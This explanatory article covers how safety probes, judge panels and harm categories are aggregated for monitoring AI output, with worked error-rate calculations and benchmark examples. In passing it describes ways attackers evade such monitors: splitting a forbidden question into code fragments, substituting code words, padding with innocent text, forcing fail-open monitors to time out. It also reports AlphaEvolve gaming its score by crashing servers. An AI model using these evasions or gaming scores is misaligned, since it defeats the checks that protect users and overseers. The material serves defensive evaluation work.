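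The paper's explanation of the attention probe's performance does not fit the reported results. The researchers write that softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning it raises too many false alarms, but the probe raised none on long benign traffic and missed 87.88% of the attacks. Dilution explains that result better, and the researchers also give it as a reason for preferring a hard maximum.

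Error rates depend on training as well as the aggregation rule, because training affects how noisy the token scores are. A probe trained with rolling windows but scored with a hard maximum at test time missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of long benign prompts, compared with 43.97% flagged by the attention-trained probe. An ordinary attention probe also trained on long prompts did about as well, missing 1.34% and flagging 1.17%, but its training cost 22 times as much.

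These findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. The probes solved the length problem better than the general problem of detecting misuse. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

### Error weights as a stated risk tolerance

A probe's error rates depend on its cut-off as well as its aggregation rule. Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose each cut-off by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard benign cases. A hard benign case is a harmless request that resembles an attack, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. The researchers therefore gave one percentage point of false alarms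 on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten points of misses or 25 points of false alarms on hard benign cases.

Those three numbers make the risk tolerance explicit, and anyone who disagrees with them can substitute others. The next table does this for the long-context results alone and includes, for comparison, an imaginary probe that never flags anything.

| Probe and rule | Weighted error, 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses | Weighted error, equal weights |
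|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Linear probe, mean | 9.5% | 49.8% |
| Attention probe, softmax weighting | 8.0% | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 12.5% | 7.6% |
| Attention-trained probe, hard maximum | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 1.4% | 2.1% |

With the published weights, the mean scores much better than the hard maximum, even though it misses nearly every attack and scores slightly worse than having no probe. With equal weights, the hard maximum beats the mean, and the EMA moves from second-worst to second-best. The order of the mean and the hard maximum reverses when a point of false alarms counts about 2.3 times as much as a point of misses. The rolling-mean probe ranks first under both sets of weights, which is a stronger argument for it than a good score under one set.

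The weights favour avoiding false alarms by ten to one, but they apply to rates, not to numbers of incidents, so they can still treat a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. The researchers justify them partly by the rarity of what they call "true negatives", apparently meaning real attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a one-point rise in the false alarm rate affects about 1,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate, so the weights make one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms. If one request in a million is an attack, the figure is about 100,000. The weights therefore reflect both how rare attacks are and how harmful a missed attack is judged to be, and readers need to know what share of requests are attacks to separate the two.

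Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. They published both sets of results. Under the earlier weights, the selected probe raised false alarms on 0.37% of long benign prompts, compared with 1.23% under the final weights, but missed 9.96% of long attacks, compared with 3.03%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to act as the judge, ranked first by weighted error under the final weights but eighth under the earlier ones. The plain attention probe ranked third under the earlier weights even though it missed 92.21% of long-context attacks.

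### Requiring sustained evidence

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers score a reply while the model is still writing it. They screen conversations with Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and can stop a reply midway. One alarm at any token ends the reply, so the system applies an any-of rule over time. A single misleading word could block a harmless reply to a chemistry student.

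To reduce such errors, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) trains a probe whose logits, the scores before conversion to a probability between 0 and 1, are averaged over windows of 16 tokens. During training, text counts as harmful only if the average over a whole window is high. In use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the window average because it stores only one number between tokens instead of 16.

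The probe also uses softmax weights, but it applies them to the training penalty at each position, while the attention probe applies them to the scores. It does this because each training label covers a whole exchange, and harmful exchanges often begin harmlessly. If every position counted equally, training would push the probe to rate a harmless opening as suspicious whenever some exchanges that begin that way turn out badly. The weights concentrate the penalty on the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless and react when the harm appears.

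Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, with every probe's cut-off set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe that had neither the smoothing nor the softmax weights. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and the probe with both had the lowest rate, about 1.4%. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply. They acknowledge that this may understate the success rate, since a user may have already read something harmful before the alarm.

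The full system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and averages the two scores, a form of voting among judges. In a month-long trial on real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% reported for the original version. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious vulnerability but no single technique that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

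The paper also describes attacks that no piece-level aggregation rule can stop. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into fragments, hides them in functions scattered through a block of code, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. Each fragment is harmless by itself. If every piece correctly scores low, the mean, the maximum and every windowed average are low too. Other attackers had the model use code words, such as calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

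Anthropic responded with a classifier that evaluates each part of the reply together with the prompt and everything written so far. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against a system of this kind, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the previous one. The rate per query therefore fell by about half. The two systems protected different Claude models, but the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

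He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes like Anthropic's still rely too much on a few alarming words. Their training method scores an exchange by averaging its eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. It also penalises uneven scores within harmless exchanges, to discourage the probe from reacting to single technical terms. The top-eight average applies only during training. In use, the probe smooths its scores with an exponential moving average (α = 0.1).

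A single extreme token can satisfy the top-K rule, which He and colleagues describe as requiring several windows to support a verdict. A new window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows overlap almost completely. One extreme token normally falls in 16 windows, more than enough to fill all eight places, and for such a spike the rule gives the same score as the maximum of rolling means. Logits have no upper limit, so one token at +40 among fifteen at −2 gives a window average above zero, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. The rule is stricter about short runs, because a run of 16 high-scoring tokens completely fills only one window and filling eight takes a run of 23.

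The paper reports that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the whole method's detection rate for harmful exchanges was 35.55% higher than that of strong streaming baselines. A separate comparison on chemical weapons measures the effect of the top-K rule alone. It scores detection at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and higher scores are better.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
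| Softmax-weighted windows, as in Constitutional Classifiers++ | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
| Top K windows | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top K windows with the penalty for uneven scores | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

The top-K rule gains between one and two points, and for Llama 3.1 the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. Gains over Anthropic's method shrank to about one point or less on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. A short text offers little sustained evidence to average. He et al. also name two weaknesses of looking for such evidence. Attackers could pad a harmful request with innocent text, and long conversations between legitimate experts can produce the same steady pattern as a planned attack.

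### Setting the cut-off for the whole output

A newer study suggests that the maximum can work on long texts without smoothing. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe keeps a memory that it updates at every token, so each score reflects the conversation so far. The researchers divided recorded agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A chunk's score is its highest token score, and one chunk over the cut-off flags the whole session.

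The researchers limited false alarms through the cut-off instead of the aggregation rule. Because one false alarm can interrupt a whole session, they set the cut-off so that at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set would raise an alarm. By Gao's calculation, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of chunks would flag 64% of harmless sessions with 20 chunks each if the errors were independent. On new test sessions, the probe flagged 94.1% of the harmful sessions and 5.44% of the harmless ones. It flagged only 0.80% of the chunks in the harmless sessions.

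An any-of rule gives credit for an alarm anywhere in a session, even if it comes too early or too late. Among the 2,828 harmful sessions, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279 and after it in 795, and the other 168 had no alarm. The rate of 94.1% counts all the alarms equally. This is reasonable for someone who reviews sessions afterwards, but the 795 late alarms would be much less useful to a system meant to stop an attack before it does damage.

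The same distinction affects training. When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes on one label per session, the probes got slightly better at identifying harmful sessions but much worse at locating the harm. In one pair, the score for ranking sessions rose from 0.947 to 0.958, while the score for ranking individual requests fell from 0.900 to 0.641 (0.5 is chance).

A cut-off chosen for whole sessions still gives the intended false-positive rate only on sessions like those in the validation set. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a separate collection of real coding work, some of them more than a million tokens long. Within the main test set, it flagged 2.48% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.93% of harmless sessions from real deployment and 19.30% of harmless sessions from one outside supplier, although the last figure has a standard error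 of 8.57 points.

Gao found a similar problem when testing monitors for agents that encounter malicious instructions while using tools. Each case was ten attempts at the same task, and Gao set the cut-offs for whole cases. Cut-offs meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. At a cut-off meant to give a 5% rate, one monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, although it ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time.

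Counting whole outputs also reduces the evidence available. Gao shows that an evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Splitting 59 sessions into thousands of chunks does not help, because chunks from one session are not independent. In another of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, so the procedure did not set a cut-off.

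### Pieces without a score

Sometimes a judge cannot score a piece, perhaps because the piece is an image and the judge reads only text, or because the judge runs out of time. The software then needs a rule for the missing score, and users may never notice which rule it applies. Microsoft's PyRIT scores messages that can contain several parts, such as text and images. By default, it returns "true" if the judge returns "true" for any part, and it takes the maximum of numerical scores. These defaults are cautious when "true" and high numbers mean harm. They do not affect how the judge weighs paragraphs within a single text part.

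When PyRIT has nothing to score, a true-or-false judge returns "false" by default. If the question was whether the message is harmful, "false" means safe, so an unexamined message passes the test. If the evaluator inverts a refusal judge to detect compliance, the default becomes "true", and the unexamined message counts as a successful attack. The same default makes a system look safer or more dangerous depending on how the evaluator phrased the question.

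Even one missing score can change the result. Suppose four pieces have harm scores of 0.6, a fifth has no score, and the cut-off is 0.5. If the evaluator leaves out the fifth piece, the mean is 0.6 and the output fails. If the software records the missing score as zero, the mean is 0.48 and the output passes. Recording it as 1, the most cautious choice, gives a mean of 0.68. Under the maximum or any-of rule, leaving a piece out has the same effect as calling it harmless, so an evaluator who drops unscored pieces is making the lenient choice.

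When a live monitor gives no answer, a system that fails open lets the text through, and one that fails closed blocks it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for running probes on live traffic. The library lets operators set a time limit for a probe and choose whether the system fails open or closed when the limit passes.

An attack can itself cause gaps. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and error, to search for better jailbreaks. Their scoring initially counted a missing response as a success, so AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers, which earned a high score without getting any harmful help. The researchers fixed this by counting a missing response as a failure. A monitor that fails open has the opposite weakness. It treats a missing score as safe, so an attacker can bypass it by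 making it time out.

Alfano and colleagues publish their rule for missing scores and the number missing, so readers can calculate how much the gaps could matter. They count chunks without a score as unflagged and exclude chunks that the labelling process could not classify as harmful or harmless. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the language models they compared with their probe, was missing 394 of 116,589 chunk scores. It caught 52.0% of the 25,004 harmful chunks, and that figure would rise only to 53.6% even if every missing score belonged to a harmful chunk that it would have flagged.

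## Combining the verdicts of several judges

A single judge misses some harm and flags some harmless text, so evaluators often send the same output to several judges and combine their verdicts. Any-of, majority and all-of are all m-of-n rules, which flag an output when at least m of n judges flag it. If each judge flags an output with probability p, independently of the others, the panel flags it with probability:

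P = C(n, m) · pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ + … + C(n, n) · pⁿ

Each term covers one possible number of flags, from m to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If p is each judge's true-positive rate, the sum is the panel's true-positive rate, and the same holds for false-positive rates.

Suppose three judges each have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and 1% of the outputs are harmful.

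| Rule | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs flagged | Reported harm rate | Flagged outputs that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 5% | 5.8% | 14% |
| Any-of | 99.2% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 7% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 56% |
| All-of | 51.2% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 98% |

The any-of rule catches nearly all the harm, but its estimate of the harm rate is 15 times the true rate, because 99% of the outputs are harmless and any of the three judges can raise a false alarm on each one. The all-of rule misses almost half the harm, yet its estimate is the closest in percentage points. The best rule for catching harm can therefore be the worst for estimating its rate. A team that wants to find dangerous outputs and read them by hand might well choose any-of and accept reading 15 outputs for each harmful one, but it could not use the share of outputs flagged as an estimate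 of the harm rate.

### Correcting the rate for judge error

The reported rates in the table come from a formula that holds for any judge or panel:

reported rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the harmful outputs the panel catches, and the second counts the harmless ones it flags by mistake. For each panel, missed harm and false alarms cancel out at only one true rate of harm, which is 95% for the any-of panel, 6.5% for the majority panel and 0.03% for the all-of panel. A panel overstates harm below that rate and understates it above. The majority panel reports 1.6% for an assistant whose true rate is 1%, and 27.4% for one whose true rate is 30%, so it makes the two look more alike than they are.

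An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This correction recovers the 1% under all three rules, but small errors in the judges' assumed rates can make the estimate badly wrong. If each judge's false-positive rate is really 4% and the evaluator assumes 5%, the any-of rate is 12.4% and the correction turns it into −2.2%, which is impossible. The same error gives 0.7% under majority and 0.99% under all-of. All-of depends more on the true-positive rate. If that rate is really 75% and the evaluator assumes 80%, the corrected all-of estimate falls to 0.8%, while any-of still gives 0.99%.

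A judge may also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each, yet on average it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures are consistent with a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is the same for both systems.

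Judges can make more errors on one system than on another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges frequently mistook one distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend measuring judge error separately for each system and each attack. Adding judges with the same weakness does not help, and the any-of rule widens the gap between the systems' reported harm rates. Suppose two assistants each have a true harm rate of 1%, but three judges each wrongly flag 5% of one assistant's harmless outputs and 10% of the other's. The reported harm rates are then 15.1% and 27.8% under any-of, and 1.6% and 3.7% under majority.

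### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives a mathematical basis for expecting a panel to do better than its members. If voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right with the same probability above 50%, and they vote independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists equal competence and a choice between two options among the theorem's assumptions.

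When judges score harm, Condorcet's condition that each judge be right more than 50% of the time has to hold separately for harmful and harmless outputs. Suppose a judge catches only 40% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of outputs are harmful, this judge is right 98.4% of the time, which seems to meet the condition easily. But a majority vote of three such judges catches only 35% of harmful outputs, and larger panels catch even fewer, because majority voting strengthens whatever most judges tend to do, including missing harm. An any-of rule, which flags an output if at least one judge flags it, catches 78% with the same three judges.

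The reliability of a majority verdict also depends on the size of the majority. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when the vote splits 8 to 6.

That calculation assumes that harmful and harmless outputs are equally common, but harmful outputs are usually rare. For the three judges in the first table, an output that all three flag has a 98% chance of being harmful, while one that two flag has only a 35% chance. The majority rule labels both as harmful, although most outputs with two flags are harmless. Publishing the vote counts would therefore be more informative than publishing only the majority verdict.

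### Judges that make the same mistakes

These figures are for judges whose errors are independent. The next table shows results for the same three judges when their errors are correlated. It uses a simple model in which the judges all give one common verdict on a fixed fraction of outputs and vote independently on the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between their errors.

| Rule | Harm caught, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 | Reported rate, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
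|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 99.2% | 89.6% | 80% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Majority | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.8% |
| All-of | 51.2% | 65.6% | 80% | 0.5% | 3.1% | 5.8% |

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 1, three judges are no better than one under any rule. When errors are correlated, the any-of rule loses its main advantage, because the second and third judges rarely catch what the first missed. The majority rule also loses some detection, but the larger effect is on false alarms, which rise from 0.7% of harmless outputs to 2.9% at a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the three judges' separate harm rates gives 5.8% at every correlation, because the average does not depend on whether their errors coincide.

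Measured correlations among language-model judges are often this high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On 300 pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation was 0.60. Frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as often as three Gemini models did, so mixing companies did not help much.

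Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation]

The three frontier judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. However large a panel is, its equivalent number of independent judges cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation between its members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven model families. Those nine are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a larger panel with the same correlation could not exceed 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations for an online shopping task were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

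The effective number measures the precision of an average, so it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. When Kohli's nine judges classified the logical relation between pairs of sentences, their majority was right 72% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The SynthAVE panel, however, outperformed each of its members, so correlated judges can still be worth combining.

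A majority can even do worse than its average member. On the safety pairs, the three frontier judges averaged 71% accuracy and their majority scored 68%. The difference is about nine pairs out of 300, so it could be chance, but it could also arise if some pairs contain a trap that misleads most judges. Suppose every judge is always right on the same 60% of the pairs and has an independent 30% chance of being right on each of the others, which contain the trap. The average accuracy is 72%, but the majority is right on only 22% of the trap pairs and 69% overall. The error correlation in this example is 0.58, close to the measured value.

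*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that under one common model of correlated voters, the accuracy of a three-judge majority falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises, where p is the accuracy of a single judge and is above one half. In that model, a majority never does worse than a single judge. The trap example violates the model's assumptions, and the paper notes that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how a majority of three performs. To find out how a panel performs, an evaluator has to test it on outputs with trusted labels.

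Correlation between judges also makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. For one category of RewardBench, they found a significant preference in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as a single observation.

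Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent but did not always improve the verdicts. Adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, which was better than the six frontier judges alone but worse than GPT, Claude and Grok together, at 93.3%.

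### Voting in industrial safety systems

Engineers face a similar choice when they design systems that shut down a chemical plant or a reactor in an emergency. They call a failure to shut down in a real emergency a missed trip, and the shutdown of a healthy plant a spurious trip. A spurious trip interrupts production and can create new dangers during the restart. Two common designs are 1-out-of-2 voting, an any-of rule in which either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, and 2-out-of-3 voting, a majority rule in which two of three sensors must agree.

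Let q be the chance that a sensor misses an emergency and s the chance that it raises a false alarm on a given day. If the sensors fail independently:

| Design | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | q | s |
| 1-out-of-2 | q² | 2s − s² |
| 2-out-of-3 | 3q² − 2q³ | 3s² − 2s³ |

Both designs miss far fewer emergencies than a single sensor. The 1-out-of-2 design misses about a third as many as 2-out-of-3, but it produces nearly twice as many spurious trips as a single sensor, while 2-out-of-3 produces almost none.

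The designer can then weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Suppose q is 1%, s is 0.1%, and a real emergency happens once in ten years. The 1-out-of-2 design causes 0.73 spurious trips a year, while 2-out-of-3 causes about one in 900 years. But 1-out-of-2 misses about two fewer emergencies every 100,000 years. Ignoring the cost of the third sensor, it is the better choice only if a missed trip is worse than about 37,000 spurious ones. Two engineers who disagree about the design can see whether they disagree about the failure rates or about how bad an accident would be.

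The same calculation shows the tradeoff between missed harm and false alarms that a judge panel's voting rule implies. Among 10,000 outputs in the first table, switching from majority to any-of catches about ten more harmful outputs and flags about 1,340 more harmless ones. The switch is worth making if missing a harmful output is worse than about 140 false alarms. Switching from all-of to majority adds fewer than two false alarms for each extra harmful output caught, so all-of makes sense as a filter only where a false alarm is nearly as bad as a missed harmful output.

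Engineers also plan for common-cause failures, such as a power cut or a calibration mistake that disables every sensor at once. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from such causes, the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.01% to 0.11% for 1-out-of-2 and from 0.03% to 0.12% for 2-out-of-3. Most missed trips then come from shared causes, which the voting rule hardly affects. A blind spot that several language models share has the same effect on a panel of judges.

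### When people disagree about harm

The discussion so far has assumed that each output has a correct label, but when people disagree about what counts as harmful, there may not be one. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for conflicting labels: annotators may misunderstand the task, the safety policy may be unclear, or annotators may hold different values. Better training can fix the first problem and clearer wording can fix the second, but the third requires a decision about whose view should count.

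They found all three in DICES, a dataset in which many people rated the safety of adversarial conversations with a chatbot. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions did not clearly address. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

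*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) includes a set of 350 conversations that were each rated by the same 104 people in the United States. Of their ratings, 33% were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and 6% were unsure. Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and the crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of conversations the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. Replacing the expert labels with the crowd's vote would therefore lower the measured share of unsafe conversations in this set by 26 percentage points.

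Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues. Suppose 20 of the 104 raters, perhaps most of one ethnic group, consider a conversation unsafe. With all 104 voting, a majority rule would clear it, while an any-of rule, which needs only one unsafe rating, would flag it. A random panel of three would flag it 48% of the time under any-of and 9% of the time under majority, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites earlier work with a related argument, that the majority vote may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. Adding annotators from the same population would make that vote more stable without correcting it.

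Any-of protects such a minority by giving every rater a veto, but that includes careless raters. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, including people who gave every conversation the same rating. Under any-of, a single rater who marked everything unsafe would make all 350 conversations unsafe. A larger panel is more likely to include such a rater, and also more likely to include someone who sincerely objects to a given conversation.

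An intermediate option gives the veto to groups instead of individuals, though someone still has to decide which groups get one. Oesterling and colleagues built a simple model of each demographic group's majority judgments and compared it with a model of the overall majority. Most of the group models contained rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that an objection common within one group is enough to flag a conversation.

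Demographic categories explain only part of the disagreement. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 637 raters, in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity, judge 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, and a woman gave a higher score than a man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. Reliability between raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, although the researchers had chosen images that earlier raters disagreed about. Combinations of traits can matter more than single ones. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) estimates that Asian women report fewer safety risks than Asian men, while White and South Asian women report more than men of the same ethnicity.

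The correction for judge error cannot settle such cases, because it needs a true-positive rate, which requires agreement about which outputs are harmful. Evaluators can instead publish the share of raters who objected, overall and by group. This information may also help in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that training on ratings that preserved disagreement reduced a model's toxicity by 53% more than training on majority votes.

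### How current benchmarks combine judges

Recent benchmarks use several of these rules. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) compared 12 AI agents by their attack success rates, averaged over four language-model judges. As with the three judges above, averaging neither removes nor adds to the judges' false alarms.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels a response unsafe when at least two of three safety classifiers flag it. One of the three, Google's ShieldGemma, flags a response that violates any of four policies, so one of the verdicts in the majority vote already comes from an any-of rule. The classifiers also cover different harms. Misinformation, for example, is outside ShieldGemma's policies, so a response whose only fault is misinformation will normally need flags from both of the other classifiers. For that kind of harm, the majority rule works like an all-of rule applied to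 those two.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also uses majority votes, and excludes outputs without a majority from its headline results. That amounts to assuming that the disputed outputs are unsafe as often as the others. The assumption may be wrong if judges tend to split over borderline behaviour.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for combining judges' scores in a benchmark on child safety. Three judges score each response from 1 to 5, and the benchmark takes a weighted average, with weights of 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for GPT-5.4 and 0.05 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A response fails if the average is at least 1.7. These weights give the judges unequal power to fail a response on their own. If the other two judges give a 1, a score of 2 from Claude or 4 from GPT is enough to fail the response, but even a 5 from Gemini is not.

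| Rule | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Weighted average of scores | 79.6% |
| Majority of yes-or-no verdicts | 76.6% |
| Any-of over yes-or-no verdicts | 73.5% |
| A second parent rating the same response | 78.0% |

The comparison favours the weighted average, because the researchers chose its weights and cut-off to fit the same human labels. The last row shows that two parents disagreed about 22% of the responses, which also limits what any rule can achieve.

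The three judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested, so the researchers checked for favouritism. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, they found that the odds of a judge failing a response were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own model family. The broad ranking stayed the same when they weighted the judges equally or removed Claude from the panel.

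Software can settle tied votes without the evaluator noticing. MLflow, an open-source platform for developing and testing AI applications, can combine judges' verdicts by majority, mean, minimum, maximum, all-of or any-of. If a majority vote ties, MLflow picks the label that comes first alphabetically, so "safe" beats "unsafe" and "no" beats "yes". When an even number of judges splits equally between "yes" and "no", the output is rated not harmful if the question was "Is this harmful?" but not safe if the question was "Is this safe?"

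## Combining categories of harm into one grade

Even when a panel's judges agree, each may return a separate verdict for each category of harm. Evaluators combine categories for two purposes. A moderation filter's operator has to decide whether to block a single response, which might contain a threat, a scam or both. A benchmark's publisher has to turn a model's failure rates for threats, scams and other harms into one grade. Few people object to blocking a response because of one category, but the publisher has to decide whether good behaviour in one category can make up for bad behaviour in another.

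### Flagging one response

A moderation filter typically scores each response in every category and compares each score with that category's own threshold. It then applies an any-of rule, flagging the response if it fails in any category, as ShieldGemma does with its four policies.

Separate thresholds let an operator tolerate different amounts of risk for different harms. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 for self-harm and 0.7 for violence, and a response scores 0.3 for self-harm and 0.6 for violence. The filter flags it for self-harm. Comparing only the higher score with a single threshold of 0.7 would let the response through.

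Let p₁, …, pₙ be the shares of responses flagged in each of n categories, and P the share flagged in at least one. As with false alarms across the pieces of a long output, P lies between the largest rate and the sum of the rates:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

If the categories are independent:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With ten categories at 1% each, P lies between 1% and 10%, and the formula gives 9.6%. At low rates, assuming independence gives almost the same answer as adding the rates, because independent rare events hardly ever coincide. Real categories overlap, so the formula will often overstate P. For example, an email that impersonates a bank to obtain a password could count as fraud, impersonation and a breach of privacy. An evaluator who has kept the verdicts for each response can count the responses with at least one flag instead of using the formula.

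The upper bound is more useful for planning. An operator who wants false alarms on at most 1% of harmless responses can allow 0.1% in each of ten categories, and the total cannot exceed 1% however the categories overlap. The operator could instead allow 0.55% for self-harm and 0.05% for each of the other nine, which keeps the same guarantee but makes the filter more sensitive to self-harm and less sensitive to the other categories.

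These calculations work only if judges have scored every response in every category. Many benchmarks instead use fraud prompts to measure fraud and self-harm prompts to measure self-harm. Those rates come from different responses, so neither the bounds nor the product formula gives the share of harmful responses in the whole test.

### Offsetting a bad category with good ones

Suppose an evaluator tests two models in five categories, with the same number of prompts in each. Model E violates the policy in 2% of its responses in every category. Model F has no violations in four categories and a 9% violation rate in the fifth. The next table uses pass rates, which are 100% minus the violation rates.

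| Rule for combining the five pass rates | Model E | Model F | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 98.00% | 98.20% | F |
| Geometric mean | 98.00% | 98.13% | F |
| Harmonic mean | 98.00% | 98.06% | F |
| Lower quartile | 98.00% | 100.00% | F |
| Mean with the fifth category counted three times | 98.00% | 96.14% | E |
| Minimum | 98.00% | 91.00% | E |

For pass rates s₁, …, sₙ, the two less familiar means are:

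geometric mean = (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a point gained in any category makes up for a point lost in any other. The geometric mean compensates by proportion instead of by points, so losing a point from a low score lowers the grade more than losing one from a high score. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more, and the minimum allows no compensation.

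The lower quartile is the most lenient rule here, though it sounds cautious. With five categories, it is usually the second-lowest score, so F would keep its 100% even if it failed every prompt in the fifth category.

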